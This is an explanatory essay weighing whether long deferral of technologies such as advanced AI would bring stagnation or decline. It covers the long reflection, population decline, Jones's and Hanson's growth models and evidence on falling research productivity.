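# Technological Stagnation and Civilizational Decline as Risks of Long Delay

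## What does it mean to defer a technology, and what counts as stagnation?

Deferral means deliberately holding back a technology, or putting off some other irreversible decision, until some condition holds. The condition may be as narrow as passing a safety test or as broad as humanity working out what it wants. Advanced artificial intelligence and the settlement of other star systems are the usual candidates. Critics answer that a civilization may stagnate while it waits, which means that its technology and output per person grow very slowly or not at all for a long period. Or it may decline, losing people, output or technical skill over generations. Throughout the wait, it would also face nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other threats of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

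### Why waiting can look cheap

Some steps cannot be reversed. Once settlers have left for other stars with their own laws and values, nobody on Earth can call them back, and their moral errors will spread with them. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of waiting, argues that if people had set out a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery across the galaxy. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He reasoned that people throughout history have confidently held appalling beliefs, so people today probably do too, and it would be rash to fix the course of the future before finding out which beliefs those are.

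The delay looks small compared with the length of the future. In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he put the time left on Earth at half a billion to a billion years, and the time before the stars burn out at a hundred trillion. Ten thousand years out of a billion is one part in a hundred thousand, or about seven hours in a life of eighty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in 2003, estimating that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. These calculations count only the time lost to a delay. They leave out the chance that civilization does not survive the delay intact, and the disagreement over long deferral is mostly about that chance.

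### The long reflection

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord are the main proponents of the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. They have never settled on a length. MacAskill spoke in 2018 of perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he spoke of "a million years or something". Ord guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that it would be worth spending centuries or more, and said in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that the period could last as long as it needed to. The length matters because an objection that succeeds against a million-year wait may have little force against a wait of three centuries.

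MacAskill and Ord both place the long reflection after existential risk has become very low. MacAskill's condition is that the risk has fallen to "basically zero", in a world with far more technological power and intelligence than today's. Ord describes three phases: humanity reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then reflects, and then acts on its conclusions. *What is existential security* quotes a calculation of Ord's that shows why security has to come first. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, or ten thousand years, which is the same span MacAskill set aside for reflection.

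This order is easy to overlook. When MacAskill concludes that ten thousand years of reflection are nothing, he assumes a world that already has very powerful technology and has made it safe, so his conclusion doesn't support leaving advanced AI unbuilt from now on. Critics who multiply today's level of risk by ten thousand years also miss this assumption, since neither philosopher proposed spending that period at today's level of risk.

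Ord did not propose to stop progress either. In *The Precipice*, he wrote that life and progress in most areas would continue, and he compared the period to the Renaissance. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he never meant the idea as an exact plan. The essay calls a thousand-year freeze untenable and suggests that AI could eventually do more reflecting in a few years than humans could in a thousand, in which case the long reflection might be quite short. MacAskill thought it "very unlikely" that events would follow his scheme. More recently, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim*, he has treated the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls viatopia. A society that reached viatopia would be well placed to end up with a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knew what that future would look like.

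*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a sceptical essay, doubts that humanity could make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on the weapons, and setting up either is the kind of momentous choice that the reflection should examine beforehand. The arrangement would then have to last some 500 generations. Any group that expected a rival to defect, say by racing to settle the galaxy, would have a reason to go first, and the essay concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. The economist Robin Hanson has also attacked the proposal for what such control would do to the world. The objection about sequence seems harder to answer than the one about control, because a faster reflection would shorten the period of control, but people would still have to make momentous choices before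 it began.

### A pause, a ban and a general halt

A short pause holds back one technology for months or a few years, with a planned end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours something like this in many of the cases he models. Developers would move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), then pause briefly before deploying it in full. Most of the economy would continue as before.

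An open-ended ban also covers a single technology, but it stays in force until somebody repeals it. A pause has the same effect if its backers keep renewing it. A treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) could be an open-ended ban if it had no expiry date. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) mentions such a treaty as a possibility. The loss from a ban depends on how much else the technology would have led to. It may be very small for a single weapon, but it may be most of the growth that was otherwise possible for transformative AI, which by definition would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

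A general halt to irreversible change, such as the long reflection, the leading example, would cover every field. Research need not stop, because people can abandon new medicines or better batteries that turn out badly. But the halt would rule out settling other star systems, so growth would eventually run into the limits of one solar system. Those limits are distant, and growth might not reach them during a halt of a few centuries. Whether the halt would slow progress much sooner depends on how broadly the people in charge interpret "irreversible".

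### Slower growth, plateau, decline and collapse

If output per person grows by 2% a year, people are about seven times as rich after a century. At 1% they are 2.7 times as rich, which is slower growth but not stagnation. Stagnation covers growth of around a tenth of a percent a year, which adds about 10% in a century, and a plateau, where output and technology stay where they are. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two. In a decline, output per person shrinks. At half a percent a year, a society loses about 40% in a century, perhaps without any generation living through a disaster. A collapse takes away as much or more within a few years, as a large nuclear war might.

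What counts as stagnation can also depend on the measure. If a population halves while output per person holds steady, living standards have stagnated but total output has declined by half.

Writers often treat evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for the next. If new ideas require more research than they used to, that is evidence for slower growth. Predicting a plateau takes a further argument, and predicting that a plateau will lead to decline takes another. The dangers also differ. A society on a plateau keeps its weapons and laboratories, while one in long decline may lose both the skill to build bombs and the skill to contain an epidemic, so the total danger could rise or fall.

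Stagnation is also distinct from existential catastrophe. Wiblin and colleagues discussed with Ord a case in which humanity survives for millions of years on a bad path it could have left at any time. Ord called this a failure to achieve our potential. He reserves "catastrophe" for relatively sharp moments when that potential is destroyed, so a stagnant society that could still recover has not suffered one. On this view, most of the danger of stagnation comes from what may happen before it ends.

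### The vocabulary of risk

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose a patient who has survived so far has a 1% chance of dying from the illness each month, which is the hazard rate. Adding up the monthly rates over a year gives a cumulative risk of 12%. The chance of dying within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the patient can die in a later month only after surviving the earlier ones.

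The danger from the illness is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the patient remains ill. The danger from the operation is a transition risk, which the patient runs once, whether the surgeon operates now or next year. "Transition risk" is Ord's term, and Bostrom calls the same thing a "step risk", according to a note in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

For a given hazard rate, whether the patient should wait a year depends on how much safer the operation will become. If the surgeon's improving technique will cut the risk of the operation from 30% to 5%, waiting raises the chance of surviving both the wait and the operation from 70% to about 84%. At the same hazard rate, if the risk of the operation will only fall from 10% to 8%, waiting lowers the chance of survival from 90% to about 82%.

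*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction to humanity. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are state risks, and the arrival of the first superintelligent AI is a transition risk. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals would end the other dangers. That is a large assumption, and a new technology can also create a lasting state risk, as nuclear weapons did.

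The patient in Bostrom's analogy is the population now alive, whose condition is fatal anyway because of ageing. In the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. A delay that is bad for people alive today could still improve the odds for humanity as a whole.

### The argument against long deferral

The case against a long delay is a chain of four claims:

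1. Deferral causes stagnation, or prolongs it.
2. The stagnation lasts.
3. A stagnant world remains exposed to hazards that could end in existential catastrophe.
4. The risk that builds up in this way is greater than the risk that waiting removes.

Any of the four claims can be false even if the others are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

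A two-year pause on one technology might not affect other research, in which case it would not cause stagnation. But deferral can also prolong a stagnation it did not cause, so critics can still object to it. If birth rates keep falling and the supply of researchers shrinks with them, a ban on AI may block the technology that could end the resulting stagnation.

Stagnation might also be short. If a ban starts to hurt people, they have a reason to repeal it, and if one country begins to grow again, others may follow. Anyone who claims that stagnation would last therefore needs to explain what would keep people from changing course.

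Stagnation is also distinct from exposure to hazards. A stagnant world could in principle be safe, and Ord and MacAskill require very low risk before their reflection begins. The critics have to show that a society with static technology could not reach or maintain that level of safety.

A long and dangerous stagnation could still be the better choice if the technology is more dangerous than the stagnation. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of AI safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, which he calls very uncertain, a year's delay reduces the total risk only if people do that research during the year and all other hazards together add less than about 1% a year.

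Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes fall far below that threshold. Ord estimates their combined risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that he also judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. For waiting to be the more dangerous course for humanity as a whole, nearly all of the danger would have to come from things people make, such as nuclear arsenals and engineered diseases.

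## Would a shrinking population stop innovation?

A civilization that put off a technology for centuries would probably shrink in population during that time, though the delay itself would not lower birth rates. In many models of economic growth, progress comes from people discovering new ideas, so fewer people means slower progress. Progress would stagnate only if the world's population kept shrinking for a long time and innovation depended heavily on the number of people.

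### When the decline begins

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. In a rich country, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population constant. It is slightly above two because parents have more boys than girls and some girls die before they can have children. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In its central projection, the population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

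Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the peak a generation sooner. He told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world population would start to fall in 2055, and that fertility had probably dropped below replacement in 2023. Population keeps growing for decades after that drop because of momentum, as the large generations of the 1980s and 1990s have recently been having children while their own parents are still alive. Aris (2026) reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that a paper Fernández-Villaverde circulated with Patrick Norrick in August 2026 projects that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

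Part of the gap comes from what each side expects in countries whose populations have already peaked, such as China, Germany and Japan. The UN assumes that fertility in this group will gradually rise to 1.4 by 2100, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 1.8. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* quotes the UN's explanation that fertility in 39 countries has fallen below 2 and then recovered over at least two consecutive five-year periods. The UN expects progress for women and better prospects for young families to have the same effect elsewhere. Fernández-Villaverde says the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense" and gives South Korea as one example. UN demographers had predicted 350,000 births there in 2023, but the actual number was 230,000. South Korea's fertility rate has since risen two years running, but only to about 0.8. The August paper, whose conclusion Sawyer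 (2026) reproduces in the mailing-list post *New Paper*, expects a small rebound as women have the children they postponed, but not much more without a large change in society.

The two sides also disagree about the present. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, because more girls die young in poor countries and some parents abort female fetuses. They also found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. An error in the starting level affects the projections for every later generation. Fernández-Villaverde says his forecast closely matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario. Since the UN has been revising its long-range figures downward, the earlier peak seems more likely.

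The dispute matters less in the longer term, because even the rebound the UN projects would leave fertility in those countries at 1.4, two-thirds of replacement, and each generation would be a third smaller than the one before. Among countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN gives the 24 with the lowest fertility a 0.1% chance of returning to 2.1 within thirty years.

It is much harder to say whether fertility will recover later. Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, report that no low-fertility population has ever returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent shrinkage, and they cite a statistical projection with a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300. They also report that government policy has rarely, and possibly never, produced a large and lasting change in birth rates. Singapore has set aside close to S$7 billion for marriage and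 parenthood in its 2026 financial year, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Still, very low fertility is only a few decades old in most places, so the absence of a recovery is good evidence about the next thirty years but weak evidence about the next three hundred. Nobody has a tested explanation of the fall, either. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think none of the usual mechanisms fits the pattern, and conjecture instead that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none.

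### How far the numbers could fall

Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, used the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assumed that fertility in every country would converge to 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. In their projection, annual births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century. Fewer than 30 billion people would be born after today, compared with 120 billion so far. Four-fifths of all births would therefore already have happened, as Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-term population projections*.

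The exact fertility rate makes little difference to the fraction of all births that are still to come, which is about 23% at 1.8 children per woman and about 14% at 1.0. It makes more difference to how fast the population shrinks. At East Asia's current rate of 1.2, world population would fall below one billion by 2340, according to the later version of the study that Pielke quotes. It would then halve again in the next forty years, about as fast as it doubled in the middle of the twentieth century.

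Other assumptions give a much slower decline. In November 2026 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria published projections to 2300 by its researcher Samir KC. In the central scenario of *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), fertility converges on 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to 4.2 billion in 2300, 58% below its 2100 level. The other scenarios range from about one billion to more than 15 billion. These figures follow from assumed fertility rates, and the projections don't estimate how likely each rate is.

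Geruso and Spears worry that a disaster a large population could survive might wipe out a small one. They use ten million births a year, a level last seen around 800 BCE, as a rough marker of danger that they call arbitrary. It looks too high as a threshold for extinction. If people live for eighty years, ten million births a year sustain a population of about 800 million. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of people would leave 800,000 survivors from that population, compared with eight million today, and either group might recover. The same pandemic would leave only a few thousand survivors from a population of a few million. The East Asian scenario gives a population of 500 million in 2380, and if it kept halving every forty years, it would reach a few million around 2650. Geruso and Spears think it silly to extend the projection forever.

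Where people live could matter as much as how many there are. Fernández-Villaverde imagined Thailand shrinking from 63 million people to two million over 200 years, which he called a crazy forecast. He said the Thais would have to abandon most of the country because hospitals and similar services need scale. A population concentrated in one city is easier to destroy than one of the same size spread over a wide area, but this danger, too, would come late in the decline. Geruso and Spears also doubt whether a much smaller population could sustain a complex modern economy, a problem that could arise centuries earlier.

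### Jones's model of a population that runs out of ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Stanford economist Charles Jones analyzes what happens to growth when population falls. He starts from the premise that an idea, unlike a machine, can serve everyone at once. If someone invents a better vaccine, a billion people can benefit from it as easily as a thousand. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people have been adding to it.

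Let A be the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and N the population, with a constant share of people doing research. The growth rate of A is

αN^λ A^(−β).

The constant α measures how effective research is. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if λ is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, because people find the easy ones first. This makes it a semi-endogenous growth model, in which lasting growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

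Now suppose that the population shrinks at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Moving everything that involves A to one side gives

A^(β−1) dA = αN₀^λ e^(−ληt) dt.

Integrating both sides from today to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = αN₀^λ (1 − e^(−ληt))/(λη).

Today's growth rate is g₀ = αN₀^λ A₀^(−β). Substituting it and solving for A,

A(t) = A₀[1 + (βg₀/(λη))(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β).

As time passes, the term e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero, and technology levels off at

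A₀(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β).

The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks exponentially can do only a finite amount of research, even over an infinite future. If λη is 1% a year, its total future research equals 1/0.01 = 100 years of work at today's pace.

If β = 3, g₀ = 1% and λη = 1%, the ceiling is the cube root of 1 + 3, or about 1.59, so technology never rises more than 59% above today's level. The table compares how far technology rises above today's level when the population shrinks, holds steady or grows, with the same β and g₀ and with λ = 1.

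| Years from now | Shrinking 1% a year | Constant | Growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 59% | 83% |
| 200 | 53% | 91% | 172% |
| 500 | 58% | 152% | 662% |

Only the growing population escapes stagnation. Its technology eventually grows at λ times the population growth rate divided by β, which here is a third of a percent a year, for as long as the population can keep growing. With a constant population, technology can advance without limit, but its growth rate falls below a tenth of a percent a year after about 300 years. With a shrinking population, that happens after about 120 years. A pause of ten or twenty years would end long before the difference mattered, but technology would barely grow for most of a deferral lasting several centuries.

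The height of the ceiling depends on how fast the population falls. IIASA's central scenario implies an average decline of about 0.43% a year between 2100 and 2300. If that rate continued, technology in the example would level off at about double today's level. If the population halved every forty years, the ceiling would be about 40% above today's level. The existence of a ceiling depends less on the assumptions than its height does. Even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), technology would level off at A₀e^(g₀/(λη)), or 2.7 times today's level in the example. There would be no ceiling only if discoveries made later discoveries easier by enough to outweigh the loss of researchers, and the measured falls in research productivity suggest the opposite.

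Jones calls the outcome with a growing population the "Expanding Cosmos" and the one with a shrinking population the "Empty Planet". He told Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, that he was surprised to find almost no middle ground, since fertility slightly above replacement leads to the first and fertility slightly below it leads to the second. On the Empty Planet, living standards level off but never fall, and he doesn't expect the slowdown soon. But in his model even the best possible policy can still lead to the Empty Planet if people wait too long to adopt it, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to delay.

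The model leaves out hospitals closing, pensions failing and skills dying out, any of which could turn a plateau into a decline. It also assumes that only people do research. If machines could do it, N would no longer be the number that matters. SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* sensibly notes that such models are more interesting as illustrations of how different factors might affect an economy than as literal descriptions of one.

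### Hanson's estimate of how much innovation is left

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which doubles every D years until some date and then halves every H years forever. The total innovation during the decline is finite. Hanson asks how long an economy that started at the same size but kept doubling every D years would take to produce as much.

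If both economies start at size Y, the shrinking one produces YH/ln 2 in all. In T years, the growing one produces YD(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2. Setting the two equal gives

T = D·log₂(1 + H/D).

Hanson assumed that the economy would switch from growth to decline in thirty years, and that until then it would double every 23.9 years, the average since 1980. After the peak, he used population as a proxy for the economy. With a halving time of 60 years, which he matched to a fertility rate of 1.48, the formula gives 43 years' worth of innovation after the peak, for a total of about 73 from today. The total is 58 with a halving time of 30 years and 92 with one of 120 years, so he gave a range of roughly 60 to 90 years' worth. The upper end is a little generous, because he matched the 120-year halving time to a fertility rate of 1.68. With the replacement rate of 2.1 that his other cases imply, a fertility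 rate of 1.68 gives a halving time of about 93 years, which lowers the total to 85.

These figures measure amounts of innovation, not the years until invention stops. One unit is the innovation that a year of normal growth would have delivered. In the 60-year case, the last 43 units arrive over the entire remaining future, most of them early. Some of Hanson's simplifications make his figure too high. A real economy would slow before its peak, and it would probably end up shrinking faster than its population as it lost economies of scale. He also assumes that fertility never recovers and that machines never replace the missing workers, which could make the figure too low. He regards cheap human-level AI as the main way out, and warns that policies to slow AI would make it less likely to arrive in time.

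Hanson's formula expresses Jones's ceiling in different units. In Jones's example, technology ends up 59% higher, the equivalent of 46 years of growth at 1%. With the same 1% rate of shrinkage, which is a halving time of 69 years, Hanson's formula gives 47 years. The results are close because Jones's βg₀, 3% a year in the example, has the same role as Hanson's 2.9% rate of economic growth. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both follow from the assumption that progress depends on accumulated human effort, and neither holds if that assumption is wrong.

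A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that fewer people would find fewer ideas each year, but that this would only slow innovation, not make it "grind to a halt". The reader is literally right. Hanson answers in another post on the blog, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, that each new period of a shrinking economy adds a smaller fraction to everything people have done before, until the additions hardly count.

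Another reader questioned whether the slowdown is a loss at all, since if people and ideas dwindle together, each person still lives through about as much progress as before. This has some force as a point about welfare, but it does not reduce the danger of waiting. A supervolcano has the same chance of erupting each year whether a billion people are alive or ten billion, and a civilization that invents slowly will face more years of that risk before it can protect itself.

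Hanson is also more pessimistic than Jones about what follows the plateau. In a growing economy, firms accept high fixed costs, such as the cost of building a chip factory, because they can spread them over many customers. In a shrinking economy, they would have to reverse those choices. Engineers now periodically rebuild complex systems from scratch, but they would instead keep repairing them at rising cost or let them fall out of use. If he is right, output per person could fall too, although he acknowledges that each person would inherit more capital and face less congestion.

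### Could high-fertility groups take over?

Some communities, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, still have large families in rich countries. If their children do the same, these groups must eventually outnumber everyone else and the world's population must grow again, a possibility Fernández-Villaverde mentioned to Thompson. The logic is sound, but the arithmetic suggests this might take a long time.

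If 1% of the population belonged to a group that doubled every thirty years, while everyone else halved every sixty, the group would become a majority after about 133 years. The total population would reach its low point, about 40% of its starting level, after 113 years and return to its starting level by about year 195. High fertility in a small minority would therefore end the decline without preventing a deep trough, and a delay of one or two centuries would coincide with that trough.

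The calculation also assumes that fertility passes reliably from parents to children. If a fifth of each generation left the group and adopted the majority's habits, its takeover would be delayed to about 170 years or later. High fertility has also been fragile in recent history. Guatemala's rate fell from about 3.9 to below 2 in less than twenty years, as Fernández-Villaverde recalls, and Morocco's is already below replacement. He and Norrick found the steepest falls among poorer and less educated women, the groups forecasters had expected to keep the average up. They suggest that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8, which is still below replacement. A few closed communities may well keep their high fertility longer than whole countries have. Over several centuries, that possibility is probably the best reason to doubt that the population will shrink indefinitely, but the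 number of researchers would recover only if children from those communities went into research.

### Could fewer people invent as much?

The share of people who do research is small, so it could rise. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* points to the talent the world has missed because of poverty in China and India and barriers that kept women from becoming inventors. In Jones's example, with λ = 1, quintupling the research share would raise the ceiling from 59% above today's level to 152% above it. The number of researchers would stay above today's level for about 160 years.

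Jones doubts that better education could make up for a smaller population. He told Gilson it is hard to imagine that one highly educated person could replace a billion people who include an Einstein or an Edison. He is right if the population is heading for zero, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. His argument is weaker for the next century or two, when billions of people will still be alive and most of them will have had no chance to do research. A better objection is that rich countries have already made much of the possible gain from educating more people and moving them into research. For Our Posterity reproduces a calculation that attributes about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to temporary gains of this kind. Each further expansion of research also tends to recruit people who are less suited to it. Training more researchers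 could therefore postpone stagnation for a long time, perhaps longer than any delay short of centuries, but it would take a large and deliberate effort.

Another objection is that smaller populations have innovated and prospered before. The world had about a billion people in the nineteenth century, and they built railways and electrical grids. Wages also rose after the Black Death killed between one and two thirds of Europeans, but that is poor evidence, because they rose as workers became scarce relative to land, which requires no new ideas. As for the nineteenth century, in Jones's model with β = 3 and λ = 1, an eighth of today's population would have made progress at today's rate if technology stood at half its present level, because ideas were then eight times easier to find. With technology 50% above today's level, the same billion people would produce growth of only about 0.04% a year.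 Nineteenth-century inventors also belonged to a growing population. This reply to the objection depends on β being well above zero. If ideas are not getting harder to find, a billion people could expect an eighth of today's rate of progress, which is slow but about three times faster than 0.04% a year.

The remaining possibility is that better institutions could make up for a smaller population. One of Hanson's readers argued that innovation had made population growth possible more than the reverse, and that with much better support for innovators, a world with a tenth of today's people could invent more than today's does. Hanson writes in his post that firms and governments have long tried to promote local innovation without much success. That is a weak defence of his view, since countries of similar size differ enormously in how much they invent, so something other than population must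 matter.

In the model, better institutions mean a higher α, and a tenfold improvement would make up for a tenfold loss of people at a given level of technology. But the population would keep shrinking after a one-time improvement. Doubling α in the example raises the ceiling from 59% above today to 91%. To keep technology growing at 1% a year while the population shrinks by 1% a year, institutions would have to make research about 4% more effective every year indefinitely, doubling its effectiveness roughly every 17 years. Only one of those four percentage points makes up for the shrinking population. The other three offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas and would be necessary even if the population were constant.

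## Is research producing less for each researcher?

Jones's model assumes that ideas get harder to find. Economists test that assumption by measuring research productivity, the rate of technological progress per unit of research effort. If research productivity is falling, a civilization that waits will need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate.

### How economists measure research productivity

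The usual measure of research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For a whole economy, "technology" means total factor productivity, or how much output a given amount of labour and capital produces. For a single field, it can be something physical, such as the number of transistors on a chip. If 1,000 researchers used to raise technology by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

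When progress is measured as a percentage, going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Anyone who counted the transistors added instead would find that chip designers had become enormously more productive. Economists use percentages because living standards can't keep growing at a steady percentage rate unless technology does too.

Earlier discoveries help researchers make later ones, as when a biologist uses a computer to compare genomes. But people also tend to make the easier discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. MacAskill's example is physics, which Einstein transformed in 1905 while working as a patent clerk. The Large Hadron Collider took 25 years and nearly $5 billion, according to the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future.

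The exponent β in Jones's formula measures the balance between the two. If β is zero, earlier discoveries help so much that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed growth rate forever, as in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model. If β is between zero and one, each researcher adds more to technology than their predecessors did, but a smaller percentage of what already exists. If β is above one, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

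### Chips, crops, medicine and the American economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in several industries, in individual firms and in the United States as a whole. To count researchers, they divided spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The table gives some of their other results.

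| Field | Period | Average fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 |
| Corn yields, counting research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 |
| Corn yields, also counting crop protection | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 11 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |

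In medicine, they also looked at years of life saved. For each clinical trial on cancer published in 1985, patients gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in the population. By 2006, the gain was just over one year.

The results for the whole economy matter most for a long delay, because a decline in one industry could mean that good researchers had moved to a newer one. American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth has fallen by roughly half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The estimate is fairly robust to errors in the wage data. When Bloom and his co-authors assumed that the cost of a researcher had risen one percentage point a year faster than their data showed, research productivity still fell by 4.1% a year.

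For the whole economy, β is about 3, the value used in the earlier examples from Jones's model. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. For chips, β is only 0.2, but research productivity still fell quickly because chip density doubled so many times. For corn, β is about 7, so another doubling of yields would multiply the necessary research by more than a hundred. The economy-wide value is an average over the research Americans happened to do in the twentieth century, and β varies too widely between fields for 3 to be treated as a universal constant.

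*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this evidence in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, says the paper is famous more for the pattern it documented across such different fields than for the growth theories it was meant to test. The pattern is much better established than the explanation for it.

### Harder ideas or harder growth?

Bloom and his co-authors measured growth, not ideas, and assumed that if growth took more research than before, ideas must have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas separately from growth, using patents. It matches US patents to census records of every American business with employees from 1977 to 2021. The data show the same overall picture, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

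At the first step, from research to patents, the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% later obtained about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase led to about 4.8% more. The trend held for frequently cited patents and for those that broke sharply with earlier technology. Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at manufacturers or publicly traded companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period.

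The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised sales per worker faster, and this relationship was at least as strong at the end of the period as at the beginning. The decline was in the growth that a firm's own patents did not predict, especially after 2002. Fort and her co-authors say that changes in regulation and market structure, among other things, can also affect growth.

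This is a serious challenge to the usual interpretation, but it has two weak points. First, a patent is a legal unit, and the typical patent may represent a smaller idea than it once did. The steady link between patents and growth makes that less likely, but it doesn't cover unpatented ideas. Second, some of the unexplained slowdown may come from firms learning less from each other's inventions, a possibility Fort and colleagues raise. Each idea would then be worth less to the economy, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues claimed.

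In both accounts, a given amount of research now yields less growth. For a civilization considering a long delay, the difference matters mostly because it determines whether people could fix the problem while they wait. They could if the cause is regulation or market structure, but not if the easy discoveries have already been made.

### The dispute over disruptive science

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less "disruptive". The Economist gives the size of their data as 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each one on the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption, which depends on what people cite in the following five years. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the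 references. Then

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

A score of 1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites none of the work it built on, as if the paper had made that work obsolete. A score of −1 means that everyone who cites the paper also cites that earlier work. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and twelve cite only the references, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

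The formula gives a misleading score when a database is missing a paper's reference list. In the example, the two papers that cite both would appear to cite only the new one, and the other twelve would drop out of the count. The score would jump from 0.2 to 8/8, or 1, the maximum. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such errors had created most of the trend. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the original charts of the distribution, although they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

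Holst and his co-authors then checked a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Older records are more likely to be incomplete, so false perfect scores are less common among later papers and patents, which pulls the average down over time.

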